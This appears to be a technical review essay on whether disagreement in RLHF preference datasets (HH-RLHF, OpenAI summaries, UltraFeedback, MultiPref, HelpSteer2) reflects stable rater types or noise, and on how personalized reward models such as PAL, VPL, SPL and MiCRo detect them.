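Uneven splits are only slightly more informative. If 73% of choices go to A, the lean is 0.46. Persistent disagreement could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.79, on a scale where two equal and fixed camps score 1. The share of answers with no preference behind them could be anything up to 54%, although a high share leaves less room for persistent disagreement. A million more anonymous choices on the same pair would make the 73% estimate more precise but would not narrow these ranges. Saravanan and colleagues state that if two populations produce the same anonymous choices, any statistical test must be wrong at least half the time about one of them.

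The right response to disagreement between raters depends on its cause. A developer might average it out if it is noise, build a model that adapts to the user if raters fall into fixed camps, or ask a clearer question if people have no preference. Anonymous choices alone cannot justify one of these responses over another.

HH-RLHF has slightly less of the third problem than the model allows for. Workers rated how strongly they preferred one reply over the other, with instructions to pick a button near the middle when the two were equally good or bad. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons with the weakest ratings, which probably removed many of the answers closest to "no preference". They treated all the remaining comparisons equally, and the public files do not include the strength ratings.

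### Asking the same rater twice

We can tell fixed camps of raters from noise by having each rater judge the same pair more than once. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, a rater's m is the average her answers would approach if she could judge the pair many times afresh. A rater who always chooses A has an m of 1, and one who chooses at random has an m of 0. The lean is the average of m over all raters.

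Two answers disagree when their product is −1, so the chance of disagreement is half of one minus the average product. For two different raters, the average product is the square of the lean. For two answers from the same rater, it is the average of m². Subtracting one chance of disagreement from the other gives:

disagreement between raters − disagreement within a rater = (average of m² − lean²) / 2 = persistent disagreement / 2

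Suppose two raters disagree about a pair 40% of the time, and a rater who sees the pair again contradicts her first answer 15% of the time. Persistent disagreement is twice the difference between these rates, or 0.5. If raters still disagreed with each other 40% of the time but never contradicted themselves, it would reach its maximum of 0.8. If they contradicted themselves 40% of the time, it would be zero, and all the disagreement between them would come from noise or forced answers.

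Repeats cannot separate those last two causes, as the table's first and third rows show. Separating them requires a "no preference" button, and a dataset needs both repeats and the button to measure all three quantities. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this on simulated raters, for whom they knew whether the right response was to average, adapt or ask again. A rule that used only anonymous choices did about as well as guessing. Repeats alone could not identify the cases with many forced answers, and the button alone could not identify the fixed camps. Using both recovered all three reliably. Because they generated the raters from the theorem's own assumptions, the simulation checks the mathematics but provides little evidence about how real people behave.

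Real people could break those assumptions in several ways. The identity requires a rater's two answers to be independent once her type is fixed. A rater who remembers her first answer and repeats it for consistency will seem to have a firmer view than she does. If her views or instructions change between the two occasions, a lasting preference that shifted will look like noise. A rater who always clicks the left-hand reply will also seem to have a stable preference if the replies keep their positions. People with no preference who are forced to answer may not choose at random. Saravanan and colleagues note that if such people lean one way by default, anonymous choices no longer determine even the overall lean. They also accept that persistent disagreement may come from different readings of the task rather than different values.

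Measuring every pair separately would take many judgements. For a single pair, their guarantee of choosing the right response 95% of the time requires about 15,000 repeated answers and 61,000 single ones when the true values lie 0.1 from the cut-offs. Such guarantees are cautious, so fewer answers may be enough, but HH-RLHF has only one per pair. Estimating an average over the whole dataset would take far fewer judgements, because the identity holds for averages as well as for each pair. If 1,000 pairs each got a second rater and one repeat by the first rater, and disagreement was 40% between raters and 15% between the first rater's two answers, the estimate of average persistent disagreement would be 0.5, give or take about 0.08. This would add 2,000 judgements to a dataset of roughly 160,000 comparisons.

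### What pooling many pairs can add

The theorem does not assume any connection between a rater's answers to different pairs. Reward models do, because they learn from many pairs at once, and this gives them some extra power.

Suppose 73% of raters rank three replies A, then B, then C, and the other 27% rank them in the reverse order. Then A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in 73% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two results imply that A should beat C 88% of the time. With enough comparisons of the same three replies, a researcher could therefore reject the assumption that raters share one set of scores and make independent errors.

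Anonymous choices alone cannot establish that there are two types of rater. If every rater had the same changeable taste, and ranked the replies in the first order 73% of the time and in reverse otherwise, the choices would look the same as if 73% of raters always used the first order and the rest always reversed it. Pooling the choices can show that a rater's errors are correlated, but not whether the correlation lasts beyond that occasion. Even the correlation is hard to detect in HH-RLHF, because each reply appears in only one comparison, so the conclusions depend on how well the model identifies similar replies.

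Pooling pairs can even hide what annotators disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in a proof about voting rules. One annotator ranks three options *b*, *a*, *c* and another ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. A second pair of annotators ranks them *a*, *b*, *c* and *c*, *b*, *a*. In both groups, every comparison is a one-to-one tie, so no reward model trained on anonymous pairs could tell the groups apart. But the first group would probably accept *a* as a compromise, because neither member ranks it last, and the second would probably accept *b* for the same reason.

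If each annotator ranked all three options at once, the difference would be obvious. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis reached a related result in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025). According to Saravanan and colleagues, they assume that raters have different lasting preferences and ask whether the data can reveal them. Choices between two replies are not enough, but richer answers, such as rankings, can be. A "no preference" button and repeated answers help to establish that lasting disagreement exists, while rankings help to describe it once a researcher has reason to assume it.

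Worker codes would also help reveal a worker's consistent preferences, even if the worker never saw the same pair twice. If a worker picks the shorter reply in 90 out of 100 pairs while most workers split evenly, chance is not a credible explanation. The 100 choices act like repeats, provided that length is what they have in common. Without codes, readers of the file can't tell which choices came from the same worker.

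### What Anthropic disclosed about its workers

Even a drop in r² on the original labels would be hard to interpret, because the two halves of HH-RLHF differ in their instructions, their prompts and, to some extent, their raters. A model trained on the original comparisons could pick up any of these differences. Bai and colleagues divided the workers into two groups. About 30 "select" workers regularly received high-priority tasks. Roughly half of them came from the freelancing site Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A larger group of ordinary Mechanical Turk workers received mainly red-teaming tasks, less regularly.

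A survey of both groups received 115 replies from the general workers and 28 from the select workers. The figure of about 115 workers in *MixDPO* matches the general workers alone, so it probably leaves out the select workers, who did much of the work. The groups differed in age, for example, with 89% of the select workers under 45, compared with 59% of the general workers. The replies were anonymous, so they can't be used to test whether older and younger workers chose differently.

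Bai and colleagues read samples of the workers' conversations and kept the people who wrote well and varied their topics, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. They did not select workers for agreement with one another or with the researchers. They also had workers review each other's conversations, but agreement between writer and reviewer was a poor guide to quality. Workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to choose between. In a dataset that recorded only the disagreement, those workers would have looked like people with unusual tastes.

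The 63% agreement between researchers and workers is also limited evidence of different types of rater. It comes from about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected were unrepresentative because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Random errors by workers would explain this, because a model trained on many workers' choices averages them out. But fixed groups of workers with different preferences would also explain it if the researchers happened to agree with the larger group, whose preferences the model would mostly learn. Bai and colleagues report no figure for how often a worker gave the same answer to a repeated comparison.

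The instructions changed as well. The researchers talked to the select workers daily on Slack and discussed difficult cases with the group. Partway through the project, they sent these workers more advanced suggestions, including one to treat factual inaccuracy, or at least confident inaccuracy, as harmful. The basic red-teaming instructions had asked for obnoxious, offensive and harmful replies. A worker who followed the suggestion may have judged the same pair differently before and after receiving it, and differently from general workers who never received it. In the public files, this would look the same as two types of rater with different ideas of harm.

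During the last stage of collection, Upwork workers could edit a chatbot reply, and the dataset stored the edited version as the winner over the original, so some records are not choices between two chatbot replies. Bai and colleagues estimate that this affected less than 10% of the data from that stage.

Anthropic must once have had much of this information, since it had to know who had produced what to identify its most prolific workers. If it still has those records, it could release anonymous worker codes with dates and each worker's group, and researchers could then check whether individual workers' choices follow lasting patterns. Repeated answers and a "no preference" option would require new data collection.

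## Do the workers who compared summaries differ in what they prefer?

OpenAI's Reddit summary comparisons include worker codes, which HH-RLHF lacks, so researchers can test whether a model predicts choices better when given the worker's code. Two groups tried this on the workers' real choices in 2024, and neither found a convincing gain. But OpenAI had hired and kept workers partly because they agreed with its own researchers, and the models in both tests predicted choices poorly. The tests could therefore have missed moderate differences in taste.

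### How OpenAI selected its workers

The instructions to workers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* list six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: it captures the essence of the post, reads clearly, is accurate, serves the same purpose as the post, is concise and matches the post's style. They also tell workers there are no firm rules for trading one quality off against another. This leaves some room for taste, so one worker might forgive a small inaccuracy in a summary that covers more of the post, while another might not.

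OpenAI's researchers wanted workers' choices to reflect the researchers' own standard. In an earlier project, a model had learned to write summaries that labelers rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor. This time they recruited workers through Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them to train on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, workers immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only workers who met a minimum threshold for speed and agreement with them. Later they showed workers cases of disagreement, discussed difficult comparisons in a chat room and on video calls, and fired the lowest performers.

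This kind of screening can remove almost all raters of one type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of applicants share the researchers' taste and agree with them 80% of the time, while the other 30% have a different taste and agree 60% of the time. If the researchers test everyone on 100 comparisons and require 70 matches, nearly all of the first group will pass but only about 3% of the second. The second group would shrink from 30% of applicants to about 1% of the workforce.

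### What the agreement rates leave open

On one set of comparisons, the workers agreed with the researchers about as often (77%, ±2 points) as the researchers agreed with one another (73%, ±4 points). When the researchers discussed the comparisons first, they agreed about 95% of the time, so much of their disagreement probably came from oversights or an unclear standard, although discussion can also simply persuade people.

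Across the training data, two workers agreed 72% of the time. If each worker has the same chance of choosing the better summary in every pair, that chance must be about 83%, because 0.83² + 0.17² is 0.72. A majority vote of three such workers should then agree with a researcher, who also has an 83% chance, 78% of the time. Voting actually raised agreement from 72% to 77%, which fits workers who share the same tastes and make random errors. The figures would fit equally well if workers were split into two lasting camps of 83% and 17%. Distinguishing these explanations requires the worker codes, to check whether the same people consistently took the same side.

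### How PAL looks for groups of workers

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, developed a reward model that can represent several tastes at once. It places every summary at a point in a learned space and gives each worker an ideal point in the same space. The closer a summary is to a worker's ideal point, the more likely the worker is to choose it:

P(worker prefers A to B) = h( (distance from B to ideal point)² − (distance from A to ideal point)² )

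Here h is any function that rises with its input and equals one half when the two distances are the same.

The model learns K shared points, called prototypes, and makes each worker's ideal point a weighted average of them, because learning a separate ideal point for every worker would take a lot of data. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Suppose the space has one dimension, from very brief at 0 to very thorough at 10, with a prototype at each end. A worker with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has an ideal point of 2 and would usually prefer a summary at 3 to one at 7. A worker with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 has an ideal point of 7 and would usually prefer the summary at 7.

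With one prototype (K = 1), the model gives every worker the same ideal point and treats all disagreement as noise. Training the model with different values of K shows which value best predicts held-out choices. If several prototypes predict clearly better than one, the workers probably differ in some stable way.

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial users whose ideal points they generated from two, three or four true prototypes. Using several prototypes instead of one raised accuracy by about 7 points. They also built users who answered questions according to an assigned interest, such as art or mathematics, and accuracy approached 100% as the number of prototypes approached the true number of interests. With too few choices per user, though, extra prototypes could make predictions worse.

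These artificial users always chose the option that their ideal point or interest implied. Real workers make mistakes, which shrink the gain. If one choice in six were an error, a 7-point gain would fall to less than 5 points even if the model had learned the tastes equally well, though the gain would still be easy to see.

### The result on the workers' real choices

For the summary data, Chen and colleagues trained on the ten workers who had made the most comparisons. They then predicted further choices by these workers and choices by workers not in the training data. For the new workers, the model used an average of the ideal points it had learned.

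| Number of prototypes | Accuracy, known workers | Accuracy, new workers |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 59.28% ± 0.14 | 59.20% ± 0.16 |
| K = 5 | 59.66% ± 0.09 | 59.45% ± 0.12 |
| K = 10 | 59.51% ± 0.12 | 59.15% ± 0.11 |

The best result for known workers is 0.38 points better than the single-taste model. The ± figures are standard deviations, presumably across training runs, and the gain is slightly larger than luck in training would usually produce. But 0.38 points is only about 19 of the 4,921 test choices by known workers. If the two models disagreed on a tenth of those choices, chance in sampling the test set would typically produce a difference of about 22 choices.

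Going from one prototype to five also improved predictions by 0.25 points for new workers, about whom the model knew nothing. Most of the small gain for known workers may therefore be unrelated to their individual tastes.

In a second test, on a different version of the summary data, Chen and colleagues tried every number of prototypes (K) from 1 to 10. Accuracy for known workers was 60.85% with one prototype and between 60.71% and 60.95% with more. At every K, accuracy was about 3 points higher for new workers than for known ones, so which workers and comparisons were in the test set mattered far more than the number of prototypes.

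### A model with a code for each worker

Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, reported better accuracy from a larger model. They started from GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and added a learned vector for each worker, which the model reads before the text like an extra word. In the most successful design, the vector is the sum of a part that all workers share and an individual offset. A new worker gets only the shared part. They trained on 23,292 comparisons by the ten most prolific workers, all between summaries from models trained without human feedback.

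Their best model predicted 61.72% of the known workers' choices and 60.65% of the new workers' choices. Chen and colleagues printed these figures beside their own, but the two studies' results differ mostly because they used different language models. The non-personalised baseline in the first version of Li and colleagues' paper is a more useful comparison because it used the same language model.

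| Reward model | Accuracy, known workers | Accuracy, new workers |
|---|---|---|
| No worker information | 60.27% | 59.20% |
| Individual vectors, trained with and without worker codes | 61.72% | 60.65% |
| Individual vectors, trained with worker codes only | 58.59% | 57.10% |
| Five shared clusters, trained with and without worker codes | 59.66% | 59.90% |
| Five shared clusters, trained with worker codes only | 58.79% | 59.94% |

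One personalised model raised accuracy by 1.45 points for known workers and by the same amount for new ones. Knowing a worker's tastes cannot explain the gain for new workers. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute that gain to a better shared vector, but the shared vector could also explain the gain for known workers. The other three personalised models did worse than the baseline on known workers.

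They also built a personalised version of direct preference optimisation, and the pattern was the same. Accuracy rose from 60.48% to 61.33% for known workers and from 60.99% to 61.97% for new ones.

Some of these differences may be due to chance in training, since Li and colleagues report one accuracy for each model and don't show how it varies between runs. OpenAI's researchers had found that the order of the data and the random starting values affected their reward models, and they trained three to ten copies of each to choose the best.

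The results for individual workers are too erratic to show whether their preferences differ. The reward model's gain on known workers comes to about 71 extra correct predictions, 39 of them for the most prolific worker. Yet that worker's accuracy didn't improve under the personalised version of direct preference optimisation. Worker 6 gained about 4 percentage points under both methods and is the best candidate for a distinctive, lasting preference. But that is only about 15 of the worker's 360 test choices, and one worker in ten is likely to look unusual by chance.

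To test whether the individual offsets improved accuracy, Li and colleagues could have predicted the known workers' choices again using only the shared vector or another worker's vector. If accuracy had stayed at 61.72%, the offsets would not have been improving it.

### Later versions replaced the workers' choices

In a later version of their paper, Li and colleagues kept the summaries but replaced the real choices with simulated ones. In the simulation, 70% of workers prefer the longer summary and 30% prefer the shorter. Other researchers have made similar simulated users from UltraFeedback.

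*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the earlier preprint, uses the same simulated data, but its main text no longer includes the test on the workers' real choices. For known workers, a model with no worker information predicted 58.91% of the simulated choices correctly, Li and colleagues' method predicted 91.04%, and PAL with two prototypes predicted 92.82%. PAL also predicted 91.63% of new workers' choices correctly after seeing ten choices from each.

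According to the abstract, PAL beats the previous best method on "Reddit TL;DR Summary" by 1.7% for known workers and 36% for new ones. These figures compare only how well the two methods recover a rule about length that researchers had written into the data, so they are not evidence that OpenAI's workers had different tastes.

The simulated results are still a useful check on the methods. Personalised direct preference optimisation gained 32 points when the workers' choices were simulated to follow opposite rules about length, but less than 1 point on their real choices. If OpenAI's workers had split into groups this consistent and easy to recognise, the tests on real choices would have found them.

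To estimate how small a split the tests could have detected, suppose the workers form two equal camps that make opposite choices on some pairs and agree on the rest. On the disputed pairs, a model that makes the same prediction for every worker is right half the time, while a model given each worker's camp could always be right, so the gain in accuracy is half the disputed share. A gain of 0.38 points would mean that the camps disagree on less than 1% of pairs, or slightly more than 1% if workers also make mistakes. But this assumes that the model can identify the disputed pairs and predict how each camp would choose, and these models were probably not good enough to do that.

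### Why the tests found so little

Chen and colleagues blame the way OpenAI collected the data. They argue that workers who follow a strict rubric judge by its criteria instead of their own preferences, and that firing people who disagreed left a small group who all accepted the researchers' standard. The hiring process makes this plausible. OpenAI's researchers also had reservations about using their own labels as the gold standard for tasks on which people disagree about the right behaviour. For those tasks, they recommended hiring people from the groups the technology affects and letting them help define good behaviour.

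Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, though. Testing it would require two groups to judge the same summaries, one with the rubric and feedback and one without. As evidence that existing datasets are uniform, they also argue that a PAL model with one prototype can beat the best existing reward models. It did so on a dataset of images, but on summaries their models were about 61% accurate, compared with 66% for OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter reward model.

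Even with the rubric, two workers disagreed on 28% of comparisons. The rubric explains the result only if nearly all of that disagreement is noise. It might be, but a weak predictor would give the same result if the workers had real differences that it could not represent.

Both sets of models were weak, choosing correctly only about 60% of the time. If two workers agree 72% of the time, a model that always picked the majority's favourite would be right at least 72% of the time, and up to 83% if the pairs were all equally difficult. The models therefore missed much of what the workers agreed on, and could easily have missed subtler differences between them as well. PAL was particularly limited because it used fixed numerical representations of the text from a small language model and trained only about 594,000 parameters of its own. If those representations do not capture whether a summary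 contains a factual slip, PAL cannot detect that one worker minds slips more than another, whatever the value of K.

Having only ten workers is less of a problem for the tests, because each worker had made more than 1,200 training comparisons, than for applying the results to other people. If one person in ten had a distinctive taste, a random group of ten would include nobody who shared it 35% of the time. OpenAI's workers were also far from a random group. Of the 21 who answered an optional survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can match these backgrounds to the worker codes.

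The selection of workers and the weakness of the models are both good explanations for the near-null result, and the published tests don't show which matters more. The tests do make it unlikely that OpenAI's most prolific workers fall into large groups with obviously different preferences.

Two simpler tests would not need a reward model. One is to measure how often each worker chooses the longer summary. OpenAI's researchers noted that the best length depends on how a person weighs brevity against coverage, so workers could plausibly differ on it. With 1,200 comparisons per worker, the margin of error would be about 3 points, so a worker who chose the longer summary 65% of the time would clearly differ from colleagues who did so 55% of the time. Because OpenAI could assign different comparisons to different workers, the test would need to compare workers on similar kinds of summaries.

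The other test would compare how often each pair of workers agreed on the questions that OpenAI gave to several workers. A careless worker would agree less with everyone, while workers of two different types would agree more with their own type than with the other.

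## What do the user types reported in UltraFeedback consist of?

The user types in UltraFeedback are rules that researchers wrote to turn GPT-4's scores into choices, so no human made any of the choices. Statistical methods can sometimes recover the rules from the choices, so the data are useful for testing those methods, but the data are not evidence about how people differ.

### GPT-4 as the only judge

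Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge because human feedback was too expensive and slow to collect at the scale they wanted. GPT-4 scored the four responses to an instruction together, which was meant to keep its standard consistent. It followed a written description of each score from 1 to 5 and had to give a reason for every score. Among the aspects it scored, honesty meant knowing the limits of one's knowledge and expressing uncertainty, truthfulness meant fitting the facts and avoiding self-contradiction, and helpfulness meant giving useful and correct answers. A false answer could therefore lose points on several aspects at once.

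Three students compared a sample of only 400 pairs of responses, 100 of them from UltraFeedback, and recorded a win, a tie or a loss for each. GPT-4 agreed with individual students about 60% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The students didn't judge the four aspects separately, so their answers don't show whether any student cared more about honesty than about helpfulness.

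### How VPL infers a user from a few choices

Poddar and colleagues designed variational preference learning (VPL) to predict an individual user's choices. Unlike DPL, it can tell users apart, using a few of each user's earlier choices.

A language model first turns each earlier prompt and response into a list of numbers. A smaller network, the encoder, takes in several pairs of these lists, with the preferred response marked in each pair. It outputs a mean and a variance for a latent vector, z, which is another list of numbers (512 or 1,024 of them in the UltraFeedback experiments). Nobody assigns a meaning to these numbers or tells the encoder which type of user it is dealing with. The reward model then takes z as an extra input when it scores a new response, so the same response can have different scores for different users:

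P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A given z − score of B given z))

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to make the users' actual choices as probable as possible. The training objective can also include a penalty, with weight β, for moving the distribution of z away from a common starting distribution. This discourages the encoder from storing user information that does little to improve the predictions. Poddar and colleagues list β as 0 for their UltraFeedback runs, which would mean the penalty had no effect there.

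### How Poddar and colleagues built the users

Poddar and colleagues started from about 64,000 pairs of responses and made two sets of users. In the smaller set, UF-P-2, one user prefers the response GPT-4 scored higher for helpfulness, and the other prefers the one it scored higher for honesty. If response A scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, and response B scores 4 and 5, the helpfulness user picks A and the honesty user picks B.

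They then removed every pair on which the two users agreed or either was undecided, which left about 4,000 pairs, roughly 6% of the total. In the larger set, UF-P-4, each of the four aspects has its own user. Here they removed the pairs on which all four users agreed, and then the pairs that a given user scored equally, which left about 7,500 pairs per user. *CoPL* (2025), a later method for personalised reward models, reuses this benchmark and describes the remaining pairs in UF-P-2 as the controversial cases.

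The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly. The standard model is a reward model with no information about the user. The researchers built the reward models on two language models, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. The Llama 2 figures come from a single training run.

| Users and language model | Standard model | DPL (mean-and-variance or categorical) | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
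| Two users, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Two users, Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| Four users, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

With two users, the standard model and DPL were almost certain to score low because of how the pairs were selected. The users make opposite choices on every remaining pair, so a model that cannot distinguish between them will score about 50%, however well it rates helpfulness and honesty. VPL's 25-point lead applies to the 6% of pairs that the researchers kept because the users disagreed. If VPL gained 25 points on those 4,000 pairs and nothing on the other 60,000, its gain over the whole dataset would be about 1.6 points.

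If three of the four users pick A and one picks B, a model that ignores the user can be right three times out of four. VPL's gain with four users was 8 points.

VPL's errors in the two-user set probably have little to do with identifying the user. Poddar and colleagues also trained models on the honesty user's choices alone, and the standard model predicted 77.0% of them correctly, compared with 77.2% for VPL. The pairs were different, so the comparison with 74.8% and 76.4% in the two-user set is loose, but it suggests that most of the remaining errors came from the difficulty of predicting GPT-4's scores. The test is also a useful negative control, since VPL showed no meaningful gain with only one user type.

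### What separate clusters can show

Poddar and colleagues plotted the latent vectors for UF-P-2 in two dimensions, and the vectors for the two user types formed separate clusters. Each dot represents a set of choices generated by one of the two rules, not a person.

The clusters were also fairly easy to obtain. The encoder received choices from a fixed pool of 100 pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2, which Poddar and colleagues compare to a survey that every user answers in part. In the two-user set, the users disagree on every survey question, so one answer identifies the type. An encoder could sort the users by memorising which answers to 16 questions belong together, without representing honesty or helpfulness in any general way. Accuracy on other pairs is therefore better evidence than the plot, because the reward model had to use the type to predict new choices.

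Poddar and colleagues flipped some of the survey answers at test time to add noise. VPL still beat the other models when a quarter of the answers were wrong. When half were wrong, the answers carried no information and VPL did no better than the standard model.

The clusters show that VPL can recover a division built into the data, but not that people divide the same way or fall into two types, because the researchers chose both the rules and their number. If they had written one rule favouring bulleted lists and another favouring plain paragraphs, a working method should again have produced two clusters.

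### A second version of the same users

The 25-point gain did not carry over to a later version of the benchmark. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) built much larger sets from the same GPT-4 scores, with 55,636 training samples for two user types and 111,272 for four. They treated each sample as a separate user with up to eight earlier choices. They also tested their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL).

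| Users and language model | Standard model | DPL | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, Llama 3.2 3B | 62.3% | 62.2% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Two types, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types, Llama 3.2 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Four types, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4% | 57.7% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

VPL had essentially no advantage over the standard model in any row. With four types, the encoder gave every user practically the same latent vector z at every penalty weight and with every language model Kim and Kim tried, a failure called posterior collapse. They suggest that the reward model can already fit the choices fairly well from the text, so it learns to ignore the noisy z. With two types, most of the numbers in z did vary between users at the penalty weight used for the table, but the predictions were no better. Variation in z between users is therefore not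 enough to show that a method has found anything useful.

SPL creates an opposite user for each real user by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in all their earlier choices. Training then pushes the average latent vectors of the two users in opposite directions, so the encoder can't give everyone the same vector. SPL separated the types in plots and gained about 5 points with four types, but only 1 point with two.

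The same two rules gave a gain of 25 points in one study and 1 point in the other, probably in large part because of the choice of pairs. If both users had judged every pair in Kim and Kim's two-type set and always disagreed, the standard model could not have reached 62%. Many of the pairs must therefore be ones that the users agree on or that only one of them judged, and knowing the type adds little on such pairs. The two studies also used different language models and penalty weights, and the published figures are not enough to separate these causes. The size of either gain is therefore not a reliable measure of how strongly users differ.

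### Mixtures without user labels

A different approach drops the users altogether. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, describe a method that fits several reward functions to ordinary comparisons, with no record of who made them. Each reward function follows the Bradley–Terry model, and a small network, the router, decides from the prompt how much weight each one gets:

P(A preferred to B) = sum over k of (weight of k for this prompt) × P(A preferred to B under reward function k)

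If one reward function gives A an 80% chance of winning, another gives it 30%, and the router weights them 0.6 and 0.4, the predicted chance is 60%.

Shen and colleagues call these components "latent subpopulations", but their weights depend on the prompt, so the method can assign two choices by the same person to different subpopulations just because the prompts differ. Shen and colleagues also proved that a single reward function has an unavoidable extra error when the population is a mixture of groups with different preferences. The proof assumes the groups exist, so it isn't evidence that a particular dataset contains them.

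The training data came from three collections. Two of them, HelpSteer2 and RPR, contain judgements on named qualities such as verbosity or scientific rigour. Shen and colleagues made a separate comparison for each quality, with the higher-rated response as the winner. They excluded from training the pairs on which all the qualities agreed, then mixed the remaining comparisons and hid which quality each came from. These data were therefore split in a known way, much like the data from UltraFeedback's constructed users.

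Shen and colleagues set the number of components in advance, at five for HelpSteer2 and ten for RPR, rather than inferring it with the method. They found that adding more made little difference because the extra components received low weights, and they suggest merging components that make similar predictions.

Shen and colleagues' own results suggest that fewer components would have described the data. On HelpSteer2, three of the five components were best at predicting helpfulness, correctness and coherence, at similar levels. The other two were best at predicting verbosity and complexity, also at similar levels. On RPR, three of the ten did very well on clarity and factual accuracy and badly on humour, while six did the reverse. These patterns match qualities of the responses. Shen and colleagues had no rater codes and never matched a component to a rater.

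The components helped with prediction. When the best component for each quality makes the predictions, average accuracy is 81.1% on HelpSteer2 and 92.1% on RPR, compared with 76.3% and 65.9% for a single reward function. The best-component scores somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because choosing the best component requires knowing the test results. Shen and colleagues also tested a more realistic version, in which the router learned from 50 labeled examples per quality and was given a written description of the quality that mattered. It reached 78.3% on HelpSteer2 and 82.2% on RPR.

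Training on the third collection, preference-700K, comes closest to a search for latent types in UltraFeedback's original labels. The collection pools eight sources, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The mixture trained on it predicted 81.1% of the RPR test choices, compared with 80.0% for a single reward function. Shen and colleagues report no separate result for UltraFeedback, and the pooled sources differ in their judges, instructions and prompts, so the mixture's components could reflect any of these differences. No published study appears to have fitted latent types to UltraFeedback's original scores alone. Because GPT-4 was the only judge, such a study could at most find inconsistencies in GPT-4's scoring.

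### The case for constructed users, and its limits

Poddar and colleagues write that realistic preference data from diverse users do not yet exist at scale, and that this "necessitated creating our own synthetic preference datasets". A better reason to construct users is that nobody knows the true types among real raters, so a method's results on real data can't be checked. The types of constructed users are known. For the same reason, Siththaranjan and colleagues hid a coin flip in their artificial problem, and other researchers simulated workers with opposite tastes in summary length.

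Knowing the user types in advance is especially useful when a method finds nothing. The types were certainly there in Kim and Kim's data, but VPL merged them into one cluster and showed no gain in accuracy. A researcher who got the same results from real raters would naturally have concluded that the raters were all alike. Negative results on real people therefore mean little until the same method, with the same language model and a similar amount of data, has found a planted split of plausible size.

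Most planted splits are too easy a test. Each UltraFeedback user follows one score and never makes a mistake, whereas a real person probably weighs several qualities at once and sometimes clicks carelessly. Kim and Kim made the data somewhat more realistic by flipping a quarter of the choices, and SPL's accuracy with four types barely fell, from 61.6% to 61.4%. A harder test would have every user weigh all four aspects, with slightly different weights. Gradually reducing the differences between the weights would show how small a difference in taste the method can detect.

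The user types differ because someone wrote different rules for them, and those rules depend on GPT-4's ratings of honesty and helpfulness, so the types are not evidence about people. Someone who says honesty matters most might still choose a different response as more honest than the one GPT-4 rated higher. A researcher could test whether people divide in the same way by asking a few dozen of them to judge several hundred of the pairs on which GPT-4's helpfulness and honesty scores conflict. If some people consistently chose the response with the higher helpfulness score and others the one with the higher honesty score, the constructed types would match a difference among people.

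Collecting more comparisons from the same constructed users would not make up for having so few of them. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) derived a bound on how far a reward model's error on its training data can be from its error on the whole population. Part of the bound comes from variation within each rater's comparisons and shrinks as each rater contributes more of them, but the rest comes from variation between raters and shrinks only as the number of raters grows. UF-P-2 has two rules and UF-P-4 has four, so they remain samples of two and four users however many comparisons are added. A "new user" in these benchmarks also follows one of the rules already used in training, so success with new users does not show that a method can adapt to a person whose preferences differ from those in its training data.

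## Why do people disagree when several judge the same pair of responses?

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 use human judgements, unlike UltraFeedback, and several people judged each pair of responses. Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed over which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They attributed most of these disagreements to differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be. Careless judgements probably account for some too, and the analysis does not show that the same people take the same side from one pair to the next.

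### How often raters split

Four raters judged each MultiPref pair, marking one response as clearly or slightly better or calling a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters per pair scored the helpfulness of each response, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted the scores to get preferences, treating a gap of 1 as a slight preference and a gap of 2 or more as a clear one. They used the full set of about 12,000 pairs, including those with high disagreement.

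A pair counts as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a clear preference. Under a stricter definition that requires clear preferences on both sides, 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2 are diverging.

They also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Their version, quadratic weighted kappa, squares the gap between two answers, so a two-step gap counts four times as much as a one-step gap:

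κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two raters of the same pair) / (average squared gap if answers were matched at random)

Quadratic-weighted kappa measures how much smaller the average squared gap is between raters of the same pair than between randomly matched answers, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If those gaps are 2.2 and 3.0, kappa is 0.27. Kappa was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. It is roughly the share of the variation in answers that comes from the pair, so most of the variation in both datasets comes from something else. Like r², kappa falls when the responses are close in quality, even if the raters are careful.

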